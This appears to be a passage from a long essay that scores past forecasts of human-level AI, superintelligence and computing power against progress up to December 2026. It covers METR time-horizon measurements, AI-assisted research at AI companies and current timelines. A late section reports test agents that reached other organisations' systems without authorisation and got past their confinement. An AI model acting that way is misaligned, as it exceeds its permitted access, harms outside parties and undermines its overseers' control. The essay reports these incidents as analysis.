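The same gaps would appear if AGI researchers knew more than the other forecasters. AI Impacts conceded that it could not rule this out, and treated the gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias. Nobody had an independent way to tell optimism from knowledge, because the people who had studied general AI most closely had chosen to study it, and may have done so because they were already optimistic.

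The other reason is that people who expect AI sooner are more likely to publish their predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. If they expect it in the middle of their decades (2005, 2015 and so on), the median of all ten beliefs is 2050, but the median of the published ones is 2025, even though nobody has exaggerated. People are also more likely to publish early predictions because they like to surprise their readers and worry more about events that are close.

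People who compile the predictions can make this worse. The original dataset included Kurzweil's bet with Kapor as a prediction by Kurzweil that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but did not include Kapor's prediction that none would.

These effects should be weaker in surveys, because respondents are asked for a date even if they have nothing exciting to say. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with public statements by similar people. The median date was 2040 among AGI-09 participants and 2033 in public statements by AGI researchers. It was 2085 among Bainbridge's respondents and 2062 in comparable statements. Some other surveys showed no gap, and one small group of AGI researchers gave a slightly earlier date when interviewed. AI Impacts put the overall effect at less than a decade. A bias of that size would matter for near-term planning, but it cannot explain the difference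 between a forecast of 2030 and one of 2100.

Published forecasts from before 1980 make the profession look much more optimistic about AI than it was. All six pre-1980 predictions in the cleaned dataset put AI less than 30 years away, which is the median wait for the whole collection. The probability of that happening by chance is (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. Yet AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a larger early survey, Michie's 1972 poll, was not unusually optimistic. In that poll, 42% of the computer scientists expected to wait more than fifty years.

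### Had AI researchers always promised too much?

Luke Muehlhauser, who had written MIRI's 2013 review of AI forecasting, examined older forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder investigating the risks of advanced AI. He wanted to know whether AI had been "prone to repeated over-hype", and whether that was a reason to discount new forecasts. He read several histories of the field and looked up the original sources of many famous predictions.

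The founders of AI had been too optimistic. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would begin in 1978. By 1970 he had postponed the date by sixteen years, to about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, was convinced that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

Some of the most quoted examples of early forecasts are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Minsky had promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and described a Stanford robot, Shakey, as almost ready to explore the moon by itself, when it could barely manage straight corridors. Herbert Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable of "any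 work that a man can do" within twenty years is also often quoted. Muehlhauser pointed out that Simon, in the same passage, expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. This is only a partial defence, since people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines are also able to do.

By the mid-1970s most researchers had become careful about making forecasts. Between 1971 and 1992 the collectors found only three individual predictions of human-level AI, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on extrapolating computer power. The AI boom of the early 1980s focused mostly on expert systems, which were commercial programs for narrow tasks. So the common complaint that AI researchers have promised thinking machines in every decade is wrong about the 1970s and 1980s.

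Except for Moravec, whose first date had already passed, the people who gave dates around 2000 were not those whose earlier dates had failed. Muehlhauser traced 18 of the 65 forecasts in AI Impacts' collection to a "relatively tight-knit group of futurists" who met on mailing lists in the 1990s or corresponded with those who did. Another 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and five from the earliest AI scientists. (He gives 29 for the remainder, which would bring the total to 75. The right figure is probably 19, since the three named groups would then make up the 70% he mentions elsewhere.) Members of the futurist group read and answered one another, so their 18 dates are much weaker evidence than 18 independent opinions.

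Experts can also be too pessimistic. MIRI's 2013 review includes a poll from the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, in which participants guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. Of 43 people, one gave the correct year, 1997, and 13 gave earlier dates. Another 28 gave later dates, including 11 who chose 2010 or later, and one said it would never happen. People who extended the trend in chess programs' performance got almost exactly the right answer. But for general intelligence, nobody had a measure that had improved steadily for decades and would clearly indicate success at a particular level.

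In AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions*, Grace had called several common complaints about the forecasts weak, including the complaint that people always predict AI in twenty years. Muehlhauser defended a milder version. He suggested that when people have no idea how to build something, ten years feels like the soonest they can reasonably say, and more than fifty feels overconfident unless they have a specific obstacle in mind, so they choose something in between, whatever the year. The median forecast seemed to him to have moved about one year later with each calendar year. If people arrive at their dates this way, a forecast of "thirty years" mostly reflects ignorance and is no more evidence that AI is thirty years away than that it is ninety.

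His own forecast was very wide. In 2013 he thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI would come within 30 years, or 70% confident that it would take more than 100. In 2016 he gave 10 to 120 years as his 70% interval and said even that estimate was unstable. By this standard, Bostrom's "less than 50%" for 2033 was acceptable, but the Singularity Institute's range of 2005 to 2020 was far too narrow.

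### Can the speed of the brain date anything?

Muehlhauser was inclined to give "very little weight" to Moravec and Kurzweil's method of extrapolating numerical trends, even though research on technology forecasts in general had found that this usually works better than asking experts. That research concerns forecasts of the same quantity that was measured. Moravec had a good trend for the price of computing and forecast that price fairly well, but he had no trend for the intelligence of machines.

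Muehlhauser's objections are mostly familiar, but he added that every allowance he had seen for the difficulty of software seemed to rest on intuition. He noted that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that looked after itself outdoors and co-operated with others to build a home.

He also stressed that good algorithms can make up for slow hardware. According to MIRI's review, Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play chess at Kasparov's level in 1997, and a program called Deep Junior needed only 0.015 trillion in 2003. The computing power required for the same play had fallen by a factor of 100 in six years, halving about every eleven months. If general intelligence behaved similarly, a forecaster who knew the brain's exact speed would still not know how fast a computer had to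 be, because that would depend on how good the algorithms were by then.

Vinge repeated his caution about software when he reprinted his essay in 2003. Yudkowsky went further in a December 2021 essay, describing forecasts that equate the brain's computing with a computer's as a trick that never works. He argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that a figure for one cannot be used to work out what the other needs. This argument counts against his own early calculation of a Singularity in 2021, which relied on the same comparison.

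Forecasts based on computer speed nevertheless agreed fairly well with surveys of experts, which tended to give human-level AI an even chance of arriving by around 2040 or 2050. Muehlhauser found the agreement interesting but doubted that the forecasts and surveys were independent, because experts had known about Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations for years. Published arguments also overlap considerably, with at least twelve of the 21 analyses in AI Impacts' list of substantial work on the question relying partly or mainly on hardware.

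### Grading Kurzweil

A forecast that gives only a date for human-level AI can be checked only once, possibly after the forecaster has died. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most old long-range forecasts were hard to learn from, partly because they were too vague to judge. Kurzweil is an exception because he made well over a hundred predictions about 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

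In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers grade the predictions. The volunteers judged a little over two-fifths to be true or partly true and a similar share to be false or partly false, and could not decide about the rest. Armstrong and colleagues called this surprisingly good. Many of the predictions described particular products and habits ten years ahead, so very few random guesses would have been right.

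Kurzweil himself counted 86% of his predictions for 2009 as correct, about twice the volunteers' figure. Armstrong and colleagues considered his self-assessment very inaccurate and thought it cast some doubt on his later predictions. If he counted most of his errors as successes, he had little reason to change his method.

Kurzweil's score for 2009 is a reason to take him seriously as an observer of the computer industry, but only a small reason to trust his 2029 date for human-level AI. A forecaster can do well on portable computers and speech recognition by extending existing products along a hardware trend for a decade. The 2029 date was thirty years away when he gave it, and meeting it also required software that nobody knew how to write.

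### A small team or a whole economy

Yudkowsky's early schedules assumed that a few brilliant programmers could build a seed AI on hardware they could afford. In late 2008 he defended a version of this assumption in a long debate with Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for.

Yudkowsky argued that a single project with the right insights might produce an AI that improved itself and overtook the rest of the world before anyone could respond. One of his main examples was human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain had enormously changed what the animal could do. He thought a few further insights might do the same for a machine. Hanson replied that earlier leaps in growth, such as farming and industry, had spread through whole economies. He thought most progress came from many small improvements that firms copy and trade, so no single team was likely to get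 far ahead. He expected people would probably copy human brains in software before anyone wrote an intelligent program from first principles.

They were arguing mainly about what happens when AI is near the human level, so the next fourteen years could not settle the question, but they did provide evidence about teams and computers. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards, which changed the direction of the field. That seems to support Yudkowsky. In 2017 he argued that AlphaGo Zero also supported his side. The program learned the board game Go without human examples, and within three days it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its design was fairly simple, and it passed quickly through the range of human ability.

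However, Go is one game with exact rules, and AlphaGo Zero belonged to Google, which ran it on chips it had designed itself. More general systems took far more computing. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3, released in 2020, with about 3 × 10^23 operations. A single chip of 2001, at Yudkowsky's figure of 10^9 operations per second, would have needed about ten million years. A design that needed far less computing may have existed without anyone finding it. Still, the people who made the most progress towards general systems were spending heavily on computers, so by 2022 the assumption that a small team could manage with little hardware looked much less plausible than it had in 2008. Hanson had not clearly been proved right either, since researchers had made little progress on copying brains.

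### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky had a history of dramatic, overconfident predictions. Yudkowsky was by then saying that AI would very probably kill everybody, and Garfinkel thought many people were giving his opinion too much weight. Garfinkel's examples included Yudkowsky's predictions that nanotechnology would cause a catastrophe by about 2010 and that the Singularity Institute's own AI would pass the human level at about the same time. He also cited Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson.

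Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples, and he did not present them as a fair sample. They can show that Yudkowsky was capable of serious overconfidence, but not how often he was wrong. A critic could find three embarrassing misses for a forecaster who was right 90 times out of 100 and for one who was right only 10 times, and the two lists would look equally bad.

Several replies concerned the two oldest examples. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made those forecasts. He had long since disavowed his writing from 2001 and earlier, and had described the date for his AI as a guess.

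Yudkowsky's age and his disavowal are good reasons not to treat the old forecasts as his considered views. They are a weaker defence of his judgement, because someone who was very sure at twenty and found he was wrong might be expected to become less sure about such things in general. Garfinkel was partly disputing whether Yudkowsky had done so. Yudkowsky was also 29 when he debated Hanson, so neither reply applies to that debate.

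Yudkowsky called his date for AI a guess, but his range ended in 2020 and proved too narrow. He also gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and it did not arrive. This is the clearest miss in the record, because he attached a high probability to a definite event by a definite year. His estimate that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving is harder to score. Nobody would be left to confirm it if humanity died out, and survival would not show that the estimate was badly wrong, since outcomes with a 30% chance often happen.

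The two failures also share a cause, so they should not count as fully separate evidence. In 1999 Yudkowsky believed several technologies were advancing much faster than most people realised, and this belief made both his date for nanotechnology and his deadline for AI earlier.

Garfinkel later attributed some of the disagreement over his essay to readers having different audiences in mind. He had written mainly for people who knew a little about AI risk and would rely on someone else's opinion. A track record can help such people decide whom to trust. Those who had studied the arguments in depth had less reason to defer to anyone, so Yudkowsky's old forecasts mattered less to them.

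## The forecasts against progress up to December 2026

The main forecasts of AI and its consequences stood as follows in December 2026. "Undefined" marks a forecast that can't be scored because its condition never came true or it had no agreed test.

| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Date or window | State now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1991 | Robots learn from success and failure, like a small mammal | 2010–2020 | Undefined (no agreed test) |
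| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 in the text, by 2023 in the abstract | Window open, 2023 missed |
| Yudkowsky | 1996, possibly revised later | Singularity | 2021 | Missed |
| Bostrom | 1997 | Superintelligence | by 2033 | Open |
| Moravec | 1998 | Machines match the last human abilities | about 2050 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Working nanotechnology | 2010 at the latest | Missed |
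| Yudkowsky | 1999 | A seed AI passes human intelligence | 2020 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Everything settled, by a Singularity or by disaster | 2025, or 2040 at the latest | 2025 missed, 2040 open |
| Bostrom | 1999 | Human-level AI "might well" exist | within fifty years | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Joy | 2000 | An intelligent robot becomes possible | 2030 | Open |
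| Goertzel | 2001 | Webmind becomes competitive with people, if funded | 2004–2005 | Undefined (no funding) |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | The Singularity Institute's own AI passes the human level | 2005–2020 | Missed |
| Goertzel | 2002 | A Singularity of some sort | 2040–2060 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Goertzel | 2006 | Novamente reaches the human level, if funded | 2012, or 2014 at the latest | Undefined (too little funding) |
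| Goertzel | 2006 | A positive Singularity, if people "really tried" | 2016 | Undefined (vague condition) |
| AGI-09 participants | 2009 | A machine passes the Turing test (median) | 2040 | Open |

By December 2026, six of the forecast dates had passed, and none of the events had clearly happened. Five of those dates are Yudkowsky's, all from before he turned 22. The sixth is the thirty years in Vinge's abstract, but the window he defended in the text stays open until 2030. The misses are therefore strong evidence about the young Yudkowsky as a forecaster and fairly weak evidence about the others, who mostly chose dates that have not arrived yet.

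Goertzel's dates for Webmind and Novamente depended on funding, and he never got as much as he wanted, so it would be unfair to call them simply wrong.

### The hardware dates

The forecasters did much better with hardware.

| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Date or window | State now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 10^13 operations per second for $10 million | before 2010 | Met in 2004 |
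| Bostrom | 1997 | 10^14 in the fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Bostrom | 1997 | 10^17 in the fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | Met in 2018 |
| Moravec | 1998 | 10^14 for about $1,000 | 2020s | Roughly met |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | about 2019 | Missed |
| Bostrom | 1999 | 10^17 in a supercomputer | before 2019 | Met in 2018 |

The dates used to check Bostrom's forecasts come from the TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large set of equations. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 operations per second on the June 2005 list, with 1.37 × 10^14. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed 10^17 on the June 2018 list, with 1.22 × 10^17. Between Bostrom's figure of 1.5 × 10^12 for December 1997 and Summit's result, speed doubled 16.3 times in twenty and a half years, or about once every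 fifteen months. That is halfway between the two rates he had used, although he had trusted Moore's law only until about 2012.

Forecasts of cheap computers are harder to score because the result depends on what counts as an operation. Nvidia launched its RTX 5080 graphics card in January 2025 at $999. By the company's specification, the card performs about 5.6 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, which is a little over half of Moravec's figure and about 1/360 of Kurzweil's. Neural networks can also run on 4-bit numbers, for which Nvidia advertises about 1.8 × 10^15 operations per second. That is eighteen times Moravec's figure but only a ninth to a twelfth of Kurzweil's. The card also needs a computer around it, which adds to the price. Kurzweil's date was too early by either measure, while Moravec, who had allowed until 2030, was about right.

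### Twenty years of a brain

These dates concern speed, but a machine that learns also needs time to do so. Bostrom wanted to educate a network as people educate a child, so one can ask how many operations a brain performs while its owner grows up. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. Multiplying by Bostrom's two estimates of the brain gives:

- at 10^14 operations per second, about 6 × 10^22 operations
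- at 10^17 operations per second, about 6 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the computing behind AI systems, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, released in 2025. GPT-4 falls inside the range, at a third of the upper figure, and Grok 4 is about eight times above it. GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020, five times the lower figure, and was clearly not human-level. So either the lower estimate of the brain's computation is too low, or GPT-3's training used operations less efficiently than a brain does.

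Bostrom allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get computers as fast as the best supercomputers. The same estimate implies that if OpenAI trained GPT-4 in about three months in 2022, four years after Summit, its machines sustained roughly 3 × 10^18 operations per second, about thirty times his upper estimate of the brain's speed.

The units are only roughly comparable. Bostrom counted signals arriving at synapses and allowed five bits for each, whereas a chip's operation is one addition or multiplication, and nobody knows how many of those would match one signal. Moravec's lower figure assumes compact programs that do the work of many neurons, so it isn't a count of brain events. A brain also uses much of its activity for seeing and moving, and it begins with a structure that evolution has already shaped. GPT-4 and Grok 4 learned from far more text than anyone could read in twenty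 years. Epoch inferred its figures from what it could learn about the hardware and training time, because the companies do not publish them. A tenfold error in any of this would not be surprising.

The comparison puts the training of these systems within a few factors of ten of the quantity the forecasters thought important. This counts in favour of anyone who thought in 1998 that AI would need about as much computing power as a brain to become interesting.

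### The road that engineers took

Yudkowsky expected programmers to design a mind in detail, start it below the human level and let it improve itself. Bostrom and Kurzweil expected researchers to learn the brain's principles and copy them. Engineers instead built large networks of simple units, trained them by backpropagation to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, and then rewarded them for succeeding at tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the reward training has worked best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

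Moravec came closest on learning. He expected manufacturers to train programs on far more powerful machines than the ones that would run them, and companies now do this with language models. He was also right that movement and hand-eye coordination would be among the last abilities machines mastered. But he expected dealing with other people to come just as late, and machines could hold a conversation long before they could tidy a kitchen.

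Bostrom correctly expected a network that learns, but it learned mostly from text, not from the cameras, microphones and limbs he had in mind. The fifteen years he allowed for neuroscience proved irrelevant because engineers made progress without most of it. Kurzweil also wrongly expected AI to depend on copying the brain, but he had told Kapor that a machine could educate itself by reading, which is close to what happened.

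Vinge's expectation that software would lag behind hardware has held up. The fastest computer passed Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's computing power in 2018, and in 2026 researchers were still arguing about whether the software existed.

The people who planned to manage with little computing power were wrong. Goertzel thought the hardware of 2001 was barely adequate. Yudkowsky hoped to rent what he needed, and estimated that $100,000 would get his project started. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of how its staff use AI, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, which would use up Yudkowsky's starting budget in less than a week.

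The evidence on team size is more mixed. Small groups have had some of the important ideas, but large companies built the general systems, not Voss's sixteen researchers with the right framework. Many AGI-09 participants also thought that even $100 billion a year would hardly change their dates. That is hard to reconcile with the field's much faster progress since it began spending sums of that order.

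Yudkowsky had warned that with enough spare computing power, people might build an AI without understanding it and without ever having thought about friendliness. In one respect, this warning described the outcome better than his own plan did. Builders today do think about friendliness, but they don't write the goals of their systems. A network acquires its tendencies in training, and its makers then test it to find out what they are. It isn't obvious how a design for a goal system with friendliness at the top would apply to such a network. Bostrom limited his argument about stable goals to machines with an explicit top goal, so it doesn't cover these systems either.

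### Are the machines general?

In 2002 Goertzel gave three reasons for not worrying about the morality of AI programs: the programs were intelligent only in narrow domains, people operated them, and they affected the world only through human actions. By 2026 the first reason was largely no longer true. A single model writes software, builds financial models, drafts documents and discusses almost any subject. It can also do specialised work to a very high standard. Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI had recently helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years.

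That is still not human-level AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities, so test scores are evidently a poor guide to whether a model can do an employee's work.

Other evidence suggests that the gap lies in tasks that need judgement and have no answer a computer can check. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of its tasks, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and Newsroom America reports that METR's employees found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring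 philosophical arguments. METR's staff may be exacting judges of their own speciality, but failures on such tasks fit the way these systems learn.

Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports a similar list of unsolved problems from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He includes continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning. A model does not automatically update when it is given new information. Bostrom's 1999 plan called for a machine with a toddler's ability to learn, and by that standard current models lack an important part.

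In deciding when to worry, though, Goertzel contrasted general AI with chess programs and expert systems, and the systems of 2026 are plainly on the general side of that contrast.

### How long they can work alone

Autonomy is easier to put a number on, though not a very good one. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR has people and AI systems attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates the human time to the system's chance of success. In January, METR (2026) published these values for its revised set of 228 tasks:

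| Model | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every seven months. Growth has been faster since 2024, with a doubling about every three months by one estimate and every four by a later one. The horizon is the closest thing available to the trend Moravec lacked, one that tracks what machines can do rather than how fast they run.

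The time-horizon measure has serious limits. A horizon of 320 minutes means that a system succeeds at about half of the tasks of that length in METR's collection, not that it can do any task that takes a person five hours. The top of the scale also rests largely on estimates of how long people would take, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for the people who failed the tasks would raise them by 28% to 47%. The analysis did not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could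 make the doubling time wrong too.

Equal multiples of task length are not equally difficult to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to re-estimate the curve relating task length to difficulty, without assuming that it was straight. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where part of the early rise took place, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the machines. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

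The largest doubt is whether the trend describes ordinary work. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, it would reach about 43 hours, roughly a working week, by November 2026. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On that evidence, their horizon, the length of task at which they succeeded half the time, was under four hours. Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

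Some gap is to be expected for several mundane reasons. For example, an employee who knows the code needs less time for a task than a newcomer does, so a "four-hour" task at OpenAI may be harder than a "four-hour" task in METR's collection. But a gap of more than tenfold is too large to dismiss this way, and Naam is right that anyone who extends METR's curve to year-long tasks is extrapolating to work that the curve doesn't cover.

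OpenAI's success rates also rose quickly, doubling or nearly tripling in seven months from 23% and 13% in March 2026. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, but 35% at launching one and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve a finished model to users.

Goertzel's second reason for not worrying was that a person guided each step. OpenAI has since formally judged a model to be autonomous in one field, cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, places OpenAI's Astra model at the Critical level, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

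### Machines that help to build their successors

Nobody has built a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense. Companies instead use each model to help people develop the next one. This process broadly resembles the self-improvement loop he described, but it is slower because each cycle includes a long training run and many human decisions.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI rated a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI had defined that level roughly as giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as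 an assistant.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, though they considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the measurement behind this estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

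METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

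Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no large obstacle to another year of progress, but was not very confident in that finding.

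METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) points in the same direction. It randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the older model reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a small pilot with a single task, and it had no group working without AI.

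Doubling the pace of research is not enough for a hard takeoff, which requires the pace to keep rising. If AI tools make research 1.7 times as fast and then stop improving, progress continues at 1.7 times its old rate. The pace keeps rising only if each improvement in the tools yields enough extra research to produce another improvement at least as quickly. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that these feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR's later finding does not contradict them, since a loop can speed up research substantially without sustaining itself. Whether it sustains itself depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the last. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation depended on the same quantity, and there is still no good measurement of it.

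Anthropic's early-warning threshold is the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its risk report of August 2026, the company said that its models had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had chosen the measure in advance and had full access to its own data, yet it could not establish to an outsider's satisfaction whether it had reached the threshold. A policy of waiting depends on somebody noticing when AI is ten years away, which seems rather optimistic by comparison.

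### When agents under test reached real systems

Goertzel's third reason also failed during 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported a series of security incidents in which test versions of their systems got into other organisations' online platforms without a human carrying out the individual actions.

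These agents made real-world plans in pursuit of goals, which was Yudkowsky's threshold for needing Friendly AI. Although they could not have held down a job at Epoch, they could still affect people outside the test in ways their makers had not wanted.

This harm differs from the one he and Bostrom feared most. A superintelligence that turned the solar system into a calculator would leave nobody to correct the mistake. After the incidents of 2026, people found out what had happened and changed what they were doing. OpenAI held back one version of Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. The company also paused the training of its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off their access to the internet. Engineers were learning from their failures, which a hard takeoff would prevent.

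Vinge had argued that nobody could confine a superhuman machine, because it would eventually persuade someone to let it out. In 2026, systems well short of superhuman got past their confinement without persuading anyone. Friendliness, in the modest sense of staying within instructions, had become a practical concern before anyone had built a machine that met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

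### The dates still open

The next dates are 2029, Kurzweil's for the Turing test, and 2030, the end of Vinge's window. Several current forecasts fall on or before these dates. Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expected AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in two to three years, or about 2028 or 2029. As recently as December 2025 he had spoken of five to ten years, though reports of his earlier estimates differ. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity. This is much harder than the Turing test Kurzweil bet on.

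The earliest serious dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. This is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and 2028 is five years before his date of 2033.

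These forecasts, like Yudkowsky's and Goertzel's, are conditional, since they assume that nobody deliberately slows down. They also changed very quickly. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. That month Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also gave separate median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for an easier milestone, an AI that could replace a company's programmers. METR's findings at Anthropic were the main reason they changed their forecasts. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to so large an acceleration by November. It was sensible to revise the forecasts, but a model that gave such a low probability to what METR found was not a reliable guide in August and may not be one now. The group published quickly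 and warned that its calculations might contain errors.

Some more moderate forecasts are also close to Bostrom's 2033. In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system. Bostrom would be right almost to the year if superintelligence followed within months, as he at times thought possible, but wrong if it took a decade.

The range of 2040 to 2060, which Goertzel gave for a Singularity in 2002, now contains the cautious forecasts. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several predictions by asking how anyone could score them. A panel of experts assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050 for AGI, defined as a system that outperforms top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan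 Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" without defining it. Lee objects that nobody will be able to say in a year's time whether this came true, and the table above would have to list such a forecast as undefined.

Careful forecasters in 2026 give dates more than twenty years apart. Some of the gap comes from their definitions, since an AI system that does research and that a company would not give up can exist well before one that does nearly all office work cheaply. The rest comes from disagreement about how far progress on tasks whose results can be checked carries over to other tasks.

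Recent progress somewhat favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that most had been too slow. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they promised in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Todd's own forecasts were too slow. However, eighteen months is a short period, and most of what he could score was performance on tasks with a clear result, which the AI systems of 2026 do best.
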